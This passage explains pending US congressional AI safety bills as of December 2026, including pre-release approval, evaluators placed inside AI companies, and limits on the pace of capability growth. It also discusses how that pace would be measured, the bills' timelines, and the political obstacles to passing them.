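If companies can't stop on their own, a law could make them all stop. Amodei wants the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's leaders likewise want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold.

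*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
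| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would have covered Astra in September. It would do less about automated research, where the danger comes from models that a company uses internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing that danger, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and its limits would apply to the pace of progress.

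Such limits require a regulator to measure that pace. Even METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. A company close to a legal limit could dispute almost any single figure, so the law would have to specify which measure counts and who bears the burden of proof when the results are unclear.

Another difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch index would rise by 21 points in that time, almost the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores.

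Some people distrust Anthropic's motives for supporting regulation. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. Requirements that only a rich company can afford could have that effect, but a limit on the pace of progress would most restrict the leading companies, which now include Anthropic.

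Control of Congress changes in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Condon reports that in September, after agreeing with China's president to share information about AI dangers, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
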